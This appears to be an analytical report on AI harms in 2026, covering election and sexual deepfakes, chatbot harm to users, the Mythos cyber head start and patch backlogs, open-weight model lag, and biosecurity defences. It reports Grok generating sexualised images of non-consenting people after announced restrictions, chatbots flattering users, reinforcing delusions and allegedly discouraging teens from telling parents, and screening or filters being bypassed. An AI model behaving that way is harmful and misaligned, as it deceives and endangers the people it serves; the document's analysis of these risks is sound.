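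Some uses of AI don't fit this explanation. The fake Biden call and the fake Irish bulletin gave people a reason not to vote, so neither had to change anyone's opinion. A fake can also take up a candidate's time, as PolitiFact (2026) noted in an article on AI ads against James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas. And a chatbot that argues may persuade better than an ad. Hause Lin and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points. But the participants had agreed to the conversation, and most voters won't agree to debate a campaign's chatbot.

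The explanation that few people have seriously tried is harder to judge. *Generative Propaganda (2025)*, based on interviews in Taiwan and India, found that political consultants, influencers and other creators tended to make their use of AI obvious, or used it to flatter their own side, to avoid legal trouble and damage to their reputations. If those risks are the main restraint, it will last only as long as courts, journalists and voters keep punishing deception, and it does little to deter a foreign intelligence service. A hostile government might also save its best fake for the last days of a close election. American campaigns had made serious use of AI advertising by the end of the midterms. Their spending reflects what they thought was worth buying, but it doesn't measure how many votes the ads moved.

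Safeguards may also have kept the effects small. According to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), more than 30 US states had laws on AI-made media in political advertising by June 2026, and most large social media platforms require disclosure. The Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant behind the Biden call $6 million, although a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges. PolitiFact noted that nobody repeated the stunt in 2024. That could be because the fine deterred imitators or because the call seemed not to have worked. Comparing states with and without a law wouldn't establish whether the laws reduced the effects, since voters in both see the same platforms and much of the same news.

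### Sexual images made without consent

Kapoor and Narayanan play down the danger of election fakes but take sexual ones much more seriously. They point out that a sexual deepfake does great emotional damage even if it never spreads widely, and that people also use such images for extortion. AI has made these images much cheaper to produce, and it lets anyone with a laptop make fake video.

Labeling sexual deepfakes as fake does little to reduce their harm. In *Deepfake Privacy* (2021), the legal scholars Matthew Kugler and Carly Pace asked Americans how wrong various deepfakes were. People thought non-sexual fakes were substantially less wrong when they were labeled as fictional, but labels didn't make pornographic ones seem any better. Public distrust of images can still limit some of the damage. An employer who knows about deepfakes may not dismiss a teacher over one, and a blackmailer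 has less leverage. But distrust doesn't relieve the humiliation of knowing that classmates or colleagues are passing the picture around.

Sexual deepfakes have many victims, mostly women and girls. In 2019, when deepfakes were still rare, 96% of those shared online were pornographic. Rebecca Umbach and colleagues published a survey in 2024 of more than 16,000 adults in ten countries, and 2.2% said that somebody had made or shared a fake sexual image of them, or threatened to. UNICEF reported in February 2026 that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had had their pictures turned into sexual deepfakes in the past year. The last two figures are based on what people told interviewers, so they leave out victims who don't know the images exist.

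The largest known episode began at the end of December 2025. Users of the social network X discovered they could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to put her in a bikini or transparent underwear. Grok posted the result publicly. The request usually appeared right above the picture, so viewers could tell the picture was fake.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 that about 3 million of the 4.6 million images Grok posted over 11 days were sexualised, and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children. The New York Times estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days. Neither estimate measures how many of the images showed real people who hadn't consented, but even a small fraction would mean a very large number of victims.

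### What limits on the tool and takedown laws changed

On 9 January 2026, X restricted image requests to Grok on its network to paying subscribers. On 14 January it said it had stopped Grok on the network from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and California had opened investigations. X's preventive measures worked within days. The New York Times reported that the number of images fell sharply after the first restriction.

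It didn't work completely. After the second announcement, Reuters reporters uploaded photographs of themselves and colleagues to Grok and said the people in them had not consented. Grok still produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests in the first round of tests and 29 of 43 in the second, later in January. Rival systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same kinds of request. But refusals at a few large companies can't stop someone from making such images at home with an open-weight model.

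The United States already had a law on such images, the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of someone, including a realistic fake, without their consent. It also requires platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The criminal ban took effect immediately, but platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up the removal process, four months after Grok altered the women's pictures.

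Much of what Grok posted would probably have fallen outside the Act anyway, because the Act covers nudity and sexual acts, and many of the pictures showed women in bikinis. It also punishes people for publishing an image but not for making one, and places no duty on the companies that build the tools. Victims have to find an image before they can ask for its removal, and 48 hours is long enough for it to spread through a school where everyone has a phone. A slightly altered copy counts as a new image. Civil liberties groups have the opposite worry, that platforms will delete lawful pictures instead of checking doubtful requests.

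Still, the Act can punish offenders and get images removed, which public distrust can't. Before it, many victims had to rely on a patchwork of state laws and each platform's own rules. Bernardi and colleagues' terms for these two measures are "avoidance" for the criminal penalty and "remedy" for removal.

Counting removals won't show whether the Act reduces the abuse. Like the FBI's count of phishing complaints, the number of removals depends on how many victims report, and it can fall because abusers have moved to private chats. The Grok episode gives a clearer comparison because one service changed its rules on known dates, but it covers only what Grok posted in public. Some users may have gone to other apps, where nobody can count the pictures they made.

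### Harm to chatbot users

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI in their own state courts, as *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports. Seven of the eight are Republicans. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it, and that ChatGPT then reinforced users' delusions, gave them dangerous medical advice and helped some plan violent attacks. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that Arizona also claims ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information with it and at times discourages them from telling their parents. The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

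OpenAI answered that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and will keep adding to them, though no system can be perfect. In August it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, with parental controls and stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations. Fortune notes that all the incidents in the suits may have happened before then. But Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, said in October that some of the new protections didn't work as intended, and urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until they worked properly.

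No court has yet tested these claims, and lawsuits tend to involve the worst cases. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With more than 800 million weekly users, that comes to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The figures don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill, because many people with these conditions would use a popular chatbot whether or not it affected them.

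In 2023, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard warned that chatbots might feed delusions. He and his colleagues later searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 whose chatbot use appeared to have harmed them, most often by worsening delusions. This is certainly an undercount, because clinicians rarely asked about chatbots and wrote down only what came up. The records also can't prove that chatbots caused the harm, since a patient whose delusions are getting worse for other reasons may talk to a chatbot about them.

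The best experiment on dependence is a 2025 study by Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI. They had 981 people use ChatGPT every day for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. People who spent more time with it were lonelier by the end, relied on it more and saw less of others. But participants chose how long to spend, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether an average user would have been better off without one.

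### Whether experience makes chatbot users more careful

Someone whose chatbot agrees with a bad idea may enjoy the agreement and never learn that the idea was bad, whereas someone who pays a fraudster usually finds out. Myra Cheng and colleagues studied this kind of agreement in 2025 in two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real quarrel from their own lives. A chatbot that flattered participants made them surer that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated the flattering answers as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

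*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar patterns in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic, where several of the researchers worked. In roughly one in 1,300 conversations, Claude's answers could have severely distorted the user's picture of reality, for example by confirming a conspiracy theory. Conversations with this or a related risk became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, and users gave them a thumbs-up more often than ordinary conversations.

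Some users did seem to learn. People who showed signs of regret after acting on Claude's advice, for example by sending a message it had written for them, rated the conversation worse than average. People who had adopted a false belief and seemed to have acted on it still gave good ratings. This fits the earlier condition that people must be able to see failures and trace them to their cause, because people don't recognize a delusion as a failure while they believe it. But the study couldn't follow individuals over time, so the rise may come from new kinds of users rather than deeper reliance among existing ones.

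Users' attachment to a chatbot can also make them resist a correction to it. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model that many users loved for its warmth, with one that flattered them less. So many people protested that OpenAI restored the old model to paying customers within days.

People can also say they distrust AI and still use it. In a survey that Xinhua cites, only 1% of respondents called AI their most credible source of election information, but one in five voters planned to use it to look into a race. That is reasonable if they check the answers, but distrust doesn't protect them if they don't.

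If complaints about ChatGPT fall after OpenAI's changes in August 2026, the new safeguards may be the reason. But teenagers might also have moved to another company's chatbot, or parents might have become more watchful after reading about the lawsuits. OpenAI could test its next safeguard by randomly delaying it for some users and comparing them with the rest, but few parents would agree to that if the safeguard was meant to prevent suicide.

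## Software attacks in 2026: whether defenders used the time they were given

The public had little time to prepare for deepfakes and chatbots, but in 2026 Anthropic gave some software defenders a head start. It had built a model that was unusually good at breaking into software, and it let selected defenders use the model for two months before it sold anything similar to the public. This is the closest thing so far to a real trial of Toner's adaptation buffer. Nobody can know what would have happened if Anthropic had released the model at once, but the available dates and counts are enough to check which defenders were ready when others got a similar tool.

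### The head start

Most large programs contain flaws, and some let an outsider read private files or take over a computer. An attacker has to find such a flaw and then build a working attack on it, called an exploit. A defender who finds the flaw first can tell the program's maintainers, who write a fix, or patch, for users to install. Patching is adaptation because it removes the flaw but leaves the attacker's tools as they are.

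On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 50 organisations that build or run important software. It also used the model to search open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update dated 22 May, Anthropic wrote that nobody, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing such a model. On 9 June, 18 days later, it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

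| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic offers Mythos Preview to selected defenders only |
| Later in April | OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, which is somewhat weaker at attacking software |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards |
| By mid-September | The Chinese company Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3, an open-weight model nearly as capable as Mythos Preview |
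| October | Researchers and companies disclose a wave of critical flaws |
| November | Moonshot AI, also Chinese, publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro; several large organisations suffer outages |

### How large the jump was

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gathered the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), two days after the June release. It combined about 15 tests, mostly of building exploits, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran its own tests, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* likewise describes Mythos Preview as a step up in a field that was already improving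 fast.

Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws that 21 large organisations published was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the organisations may have found more simply because they searched more. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had reportedly run several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview. It found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in searching was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which flaws were serious.

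That still saves time, because a person has to check every alarm. But it also means organisations outside Glasswing could have begun searching their own code with models already on sale. In April, Anthropic mainly withheld the ability to turn flaws into attacks.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Anthropic reported in May that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. No comparable total exists for flaws fixed by all the partners.

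The open-source figures are more complete. Coopersmith (2026) copied the May counts to a security mailing list in a post titled *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November counts.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to them | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
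| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Flaws reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog tripled even though the share of flaws patched doubled. Maintainers patched about 100 of these flaws a month between the two dates. At that pace they would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if nobody reported another flaw. Many more reports are likely, because Claude models had produced 37,966 possible findings by November and outside security firms had checked only 6,376 of them, confirming 94% of those.

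The delay arises because people still have to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report, and then a maintainer has to design a fix that doesn't break anything else. Anthropic wrote that a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, and that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. Companies that fix their own code can move faster. Customers of Claude Security, a product built on a weaker public model, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it will steadily shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the fixes installed.

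These counts could mislead in either direction. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, so the true number of patches is probably higher. The industry usually allows 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and some of the reports were recent. The November count excludes duplicates that earlier counts may have included, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026).

Some of the unpatched flaws may also matter less than Anthropic suggested. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, of the findings assessed by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, also found that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched flaws when its detailed ledger showed 202. The security writer Bruce Schneier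 was harsher in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, calling the programme a fantastic PR move and complaining that Anthropic withheld the details needed to check its claims.

Even a perfect count of patches would leave out the last step, because a patch protects nobody until users install it.

### How far open-weight models trail

An open-weight model permanently ends defenders' head start because nobody can recall it. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open and closed models on 70 short security tasks and on simulated company networks. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and from nearly seven months earlier on the networks. CAISI, the American government's counterpart to AISI, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber work, but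 judged it well below the strongest closed American models.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scored 160 on Epoch AI's index, just below Mythos Preview at 165. In the newest test of attack skills, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5, the best closed model of June. AISI tested both on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, and neither got through the hardest one. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated a shorter lag between open-weight and closed models in general ability.

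| Estimate | Open-weight model | Skill compared | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Models from January to September 2025 | Attacking software | 6–10 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Attacking software | 4–7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | GLM-5.3 | Attacking software | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Attacking software | About 5 months, from June to the release of the weights |
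| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 93 days |

The estimates use different tests, so the differences between them don't establish a trend. AISI thinks the gap has broadly held since July. Defenders therefore get roughly the same few months each time, but the capability they must prepare for keeps growing. The simulated networks in the July tests had no staff watching for intruders, so a model that succeeded there might still fail against a well-run company.

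### Applying the timing condition

Defenders would be ready in time if W + D > T, where W is how much warning they have before a leading model gains a capability, D is how long the capability then takes to become widely available, and T is how long defenders need to prepare.

For Mythos Preview's level of skill, D was about seven months if it ended with the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, or about five months if GLM-5.3 was already close enough to that level. It would have been only two months if the safeguards on Anthropic's public model had failed in June.

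W is harder to state. Toner and others had warned for at least a year that AI would help people attack critical infrastructure. An open-weight model with this skill arrived in November 2026. Someone who planned by Epoch AI's trend line would have expected only a closed model around then, and an open-weight one some months later. The jump eliminated the warning that the trend seemed to offer, so a cautious planner would set W at zero, though a generous one might count the year of general warnings, which makes W + D about 19 months.

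| Who has to act | What is known about T | Ready by November 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Companies fixing their own code | Weeks for hundreds of flaws, at least at well-staffed companies | Probably, for the flaws they had found |
| Open-source maintainers | Two weeks for one serious flaw, but nearly four years for the backlog | No |
| Organisations that install other people's patches | Some took longer than six months in past cases | Many probably not |
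| Schools, hospitals and small public agencies | Nobody has measured it, but they have few security staff and much old equipment | Probably not |

Past attacks show that computer owners can take months to install a patch. In January 2003 the Slammer worm infected at least 75,000 machines, most of them within ten minutes, although Microsoft had published the patch six months earlier. In May 2017, two months after Microsoft published a patch for the flaw it used, the WannaCry attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital and other health trusts in England, according to the National Audit Office.

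Delays in installing patches have since become more dangerous. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that an open-weight model can now exploit the gap between a fix being published and users receiving it. In offline experiments, the model succeeded against one leading browser but not another. Such attacks used to require a lot of time and expertise, or special access to the best closed models. Publishing a patch therefore protects people who install it quickly but can increase the danger to everyone else.

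The open-source maintainers fail the condition even with 19 months. This failure may be less serious than it sounds, because the condition counts all flaws equally. If maintainers fixed the hundred most dangerous flaws first, they may have removed much of the risk. But a single bad flaw left in a widely used program could pose more risk than thousands of minor ones. The published totals don't show which happened.

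### Attacks, outages and the cost of hurrying

In October, researchers and companies disclosed so many critical flaws in widely used software that people called the month "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes emergency responders under strain and a suspected theft of billions from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The disclosures weren't themselves attacks, and may just mean that defenders are finding more flaws. Lambert also points out that cryptocurrency thefts began long before these models existed.

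A few weeks earlier, Lambert, who writes about open models, had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had been open-weight from the start. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model. Lambert replied that GLM-5.3 was about as capable and had been available for over a month, with little public evidence of new harm. After October he largely stood by this view, though nervously, and conceded that "fine" might understate the turbulence ahead.

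His evidence is too weak to show that Anthropic's caution was unnecessary. Successful intruders often stay hidden, so a month or two is a short time to look for harm. GLM-5.3 also appeared after defenders had been patching for five months, so it can't show what an open release would have done in April, when the flaws they patched were still there. But the lack of a visible disaster counts against the strongest predictions about open-weight models at this level.

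In November several large organisations suffered outages within a week. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists problems at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency. Many people suspected a coordinated attack, but the US government said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that bad actors had caused them. They appeared to come from routine updates, security patches and malfunctions. A break-in to an unclassified CIA system was an attack, but a separate event.

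AI may still have contributed indirectly. As AI tools uncover more flaws, organisations hurry to patch them, and Grantham-Philips and colleagues note that hurrying can cause new glitches. This had happened before AI sped up the search for flaws. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate.

Outages of this kind are a harmful side effect of adaptation, which is supposed to reduce attacks. Outages and attacks need to be distinguished because their remedies conflict. Faster patching might be the right response if attackers had caused the November outages, but it could produce more outages if hurried patches caused some of them.

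Better attack tools change the choice between installing a patch immediately and testing it first. In an invented example, a hospital can install a patch today, with a 2% chance of an outage costing $1 million, or test it for two weeks, which cuts that chance to 0.5% but leaves the flaw open in the meantime. An attack would cost $5 million.

| Chance of an attack during the two weeks | Expected cost of installing today | Expected cost of testing first |
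|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| 1% | $20,000 | $55,000 |

The hospital does better to test before installing when attacks are rare, but to install at once and accept more outages when cheap AI tools make attacks ten times as likely. A rise in outages could therefore mean that defenders are responding sensibly or that they are careless, so the number of outages alone is weak evidence of how well they are adapting. Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, treats the absence of an attacker as the frightening part.

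### Whether access can stay restricted

Governments now have to decide whether to respond to the next jump in AI capabilities mainly by restricting access or by strengthening defences. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues for restriction. It proposes keeping dangerous capabilities from terrorists and other malicious users by tracking advanced chips, guarding the weights of the most capable models against theft, and building safeguards into the models.

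Toner accepts most of the claims the case rests on. She agrees that AI could make very damaging attacks much easier, that some people will attempt them, and that society isn't ready. The record of 2026 supports the first claim for software, since models can now build exploits that once took an expert. But Lambert notes that an exploit is only one step in an attack that causes harm.

Supporters of restriction also argue that a single successful attack could be catastrophic, so society shouldn't wait to learn from one. This argument is much less convincing for most software attacks than for biological ones. A hospital can restore its records from backups, and the health trusts that WannaCry struck went on working. But a long power grid failure could kill many people.

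Toner rejects the conclusion that only lasting restriction can work. She argues that any given capability gets cheaper every year, so controls have to reach more and more people while achieving less. Prices in 2026 fit her claim that capabilities get cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task to use a closed model from November 2025. An open-weight model released five months later, which performed about as well on such tasks, cost $0.28. The 45-fold difference is hard to dismiss, although these are prices for using a model, not training one, and companies can set prices below their costs.

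The second half of Toner's argument describes a stage we haven't reached yet. A handful of companies, most of them Chinese, produced the leading open-weight models of 2026. To stop them from publishing weights, the United States would need an agreement with China, which is hard to get but doesn't require watching every citizen. Controls would become as intrusive as Toner fears once small groups could train such models themselves. At present, open models lack even mild controls. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary reviews for cyber risk cover certain closed models but apparently no open ones.

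Toner values the custom of keeping the newest models private while open equivalents lag behind, so Glasswing is close to what she recommended. The delay in 2026 lasted five to seven months, which was enough time for Mozilla but not for most volunteers.

### Whether earlier shocks resemble this one

The journalist Derek Thompson argues that AI is an abnormal technology because some of its dangerous abilities surprise even its developers, and that this justifies extraordinary government action. Replying to him in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan call an intervention extraordinary to the degree that it acts on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who aren't doing the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They fear that such powers would grow with each new technology. They recall that the American government once restricted exports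 of software for encryption, which later became the basis of online banking, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software.

Their main historical claim is that society has absorbed similar shocks without extraordinary powers. Their first example is network worms, which better software and faster patching brought under control. That is true, but it took defenders years, and in 2026 they had months. WannaCry also did its damage long after defenders had learned the lesson.

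Their second example is closer to Mythos. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because they had fuller access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan ask why language models should need a different response.

Epoch AI's assessment suggests one reason. The older tools mostly find flaws, an area where Mythos Preview's advance is unclear. Its clear advance was in building exploits, for which the history of automated bug-finding is a much weaker precedent. Attackers need exploits, whereas defenders who find a flaw in a program they maintain can fix it, and an exploit mainly helps them confirm that the flaw is real.

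Mythos Preview was well ahead of the trend, which also gives some support to Thompson's point about surprise. But surprise makes planning harder for both sides of the dispute, because a rule that restricts models above some expected level of danger can miss a sudden jump too. Some defences work without a correct forecast, as Wildavsky argued about resilience in general. For example, Anthropic recommends that organisations require a second proof of identity at login and keep detailed logs, because these measures don't depend on any single patch arriving in time.

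Kapoor and Narayanan expect the transition to be rough and concede that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk. They call Glasswing important but insufficient, and accept that restricting access might help for a short time. Papadatos, a critic quoted by The Next Web, puts the risk more strongly, saying that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

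They also admit that governments have done too little. Resilience requires legislators to approve funding and many agencies to work together, which the American federal government does badly. Restricting a few companies takes one decision by the executive and puts the burden on the businesses that create the risk, so it looks more attractive. This may be the weakest point in their case, because if governments can't organise resilience, the real alternative to restriction may be very little defence. Restriction has the same problem, because it would give defenders only months, and somebody would still have to organise the defences in that time.

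### Who pays for resilience

So far, much of the burden has fallen on people who didn't cause the problem. Anthropic's $100 million in credits pays for running its models to find flaws, but it doesn't pay a volunteer to spend two weeks designing a patch. Anthropic has also partnered with Alpha-Omega, a project that supports open-source security, to help maintainers sort through the reports.

Economists would expect too little spending on software security. When a volunteer repairs code that a million companies use, all of them benefit, even those that paid nothing, so each has a reason to let the others pay. A hospital that protects itself gains directly, but it bears only part of the loss if criminals use its computers to reach other organisations or publish its patients' records.

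The OpenAI Foundation is the most prominent donor to step in. Although the $130 million in grants that Zaremba described is large for a charity, it is small for the task. The United States has about 90,000 local governments, counting school districts. If the foundation divided the money among them, each would get about $1,400, which might buy a few days of a security consultant's time. The foundation would do better to pay for something they could all use, such as a shared service that installs patches and watches for intruders, but somebody in each office would still have to set it up.

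The foundation plans to put $25 billion into resilience and the life sciences, enough to matter nationally, but it hasn't said how much will go to software security. Its wealth comes largely from its stake in OpenAI, so the money for defences depends on the success of a company whose products add to the need for them. A charity can start quickly and take risks that a ministry wouldn't, but it can't require a water company to replace old equipment, and the public can't vote it out if it chooses badly.

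Governments could pay from taxes, as they do for fire departments, or charge AI companies a levy tied to the risk their models create. The levy would follow Acemoglu and Lensman's reasoning that a company adopts a technology too fast when others bear part of the damage. But it is hard to collect from a foreign developer that gives its weights away. Governments can also put the legal duty on whoever sells the software. Since September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, and from December 2027 they must also provide security updates for new products. The Act largely exempts volunteers who earn nothing from their code, so the maintainers with the longest backlogs still depend on donations or help from companies that use their work.

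## Biological attack, loss of control and gradual loss of human influence: risks with few or no cases

The AI risks people fear most have produced almost no cases to study, unlike the software attacks and patches of 2026, which have dates and counts that anyone can check. As far as anyone knows, nobody has released a disease with AI's help, no AI system has permanently escaped its makers' control, and no country has handed its government over to AI.

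The evidence on these risks consists of capability tests, companies' risk reports and arguments. A test can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but a failed attempt is weaker evidence that it can't, because the testers may not have got the best out of the model. In a risk report, a company explains why it thinks its models are safe enough, and outsiders can look for gaps if the company lets them see the evidence. An argument can show how a disaster might happen, but rarely how likely it is.

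### Defences against biological attack

Public distrust does not protect people from a virus, because it can infect them whatever they believe. Distrust can even do harm if people who have learned to doubt officials refuse a vaccine. Organisations therefore have to provide most of the protection. Toner, who claims no expertise in biosecurity, outlines four kinds of preparation.

| Defence | How it works | Time to build, judging by past programmes | Main weakness |
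|---|---|---|---|
| DNA-synthesis screening | Companies that make DNA to order compare each order with known dangerous organisms and check who is buying | Months at a willing company; years to pass rules that bind every supplier | It protects little if some suppliers don't take part |
| Disease surveillance | Laboratories test sewage, travellers and patients to catch an outbreak early | About two years for the American sewage network, which began in 2020 | Most tests look only for known diseases |
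| Protective equipment | Masks and respirators slow the spread before anyone can treat the disease | A year or more to fill a stockpile; most of a year to expand factories during an outbreak | Stock expires, and budgets shrink in quiet years |
| Vaccines | People become immune, or at least less ill | 11 months from the virus's genetic sequence to the first authorised COVID-19 vaccine | Some diseases, such as HIV, still have no vaccine after decades of work |

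Surveillance is valuable because infections multiply. If they double every four days, finding an outbreak 20 days sooner means the response begins when 1/32 as many people have caught the disease.

Vaccines arrive late even when the science goes well. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated that COVID-19 vaccines saved between 14 and 20 million lives in their first year of use, but well over a million people had died before a regulator authorised one. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to cut development time from 11 months to 100 days. Factories would still have to make billions of doses after that.

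Screening software needs updating, as spam filters do. In 2025 a group led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins could get past the software then in use. Its makers fixed most of the problem, but about 3% of the most worrying designs still got through.

Wildavsky objected to anticipation because governments would spend money guarding against the wrong danger. This objection is weaker here, because surveillance, respirators and vaccine factories also help against natural epidemics, which are certain to come. In 2025, Toner thought the time to prepare had already begun. A government that started then could have filled a stockpile of respirators by now, but probably could not have built a new vaccine industry.

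### How much AI helps novices

How urgent these defences are depends partly on how much AI helps untrained people. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet (plausible range 2.6 to 6.9 times). All the tasks were done on a computer. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices weren't getting all the help the models could give.

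The laboratory evidence is less alarming. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of novices doing hands-on laboratory work. About 5% of those with AI completed the whole exercise, compared with about 7% of those without. So few people finished in either group that the trial can't rule out a moderate benefit from AI.

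Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave correct advice more often. If wrong advice contributed to the trial's result, a repeat with current models might turn out differently, so the result doesn't establish that the need for practical skill protects society.

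Company tests don't settle the matter. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's model worked in a simulated laboratory on harmless stand-ins. A more realistic test could be dangerous, but a simulation leaves out the things that go wrong in a real laboratory. In a reply reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had seen concerning results in its own trials with novices and had blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons.

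### Later steps and single failures

Kapoor and Narayanan, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, argue that a biological attack requires materials, specialised equipment and practical know-how as well as information. Governments can act on these other requirements now, without controlling AI, by screening orders, tracking dangerous materials and hiring trusted experts to look for gaps.

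In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) warn biosecurity professionals against relying too much on one of these obstacles, the attacker's lack of laboratory experience. This weakens Kapoor and Narayanan's argument, but most of it still holds. A government can make DNA suppliers check their customers, even though it can't stop people from learning laboratory skills.

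The usual objection is that a single failure would be too many. Suppose, using invented numbers, that three independent defences each stop 70% of attempts. Then 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, of attempts would get past all three. If ten people each try once, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.973¹⁰, or about 24%. If 100 people try, it is about 94%. Layers of defence can therefore work well while attempts are rare but still fail if AI makes attempts common.

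This is a good reason to keep limits on models alongside the other defences, since the limits reduce the number of capable attackers. But the limits can also fail. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the company's document, Anthropic disclosed that a gap in the filters meant to block chemical and biological misuse had escaped its notice for eleven months. People can also run open-weight models without any company's filters.

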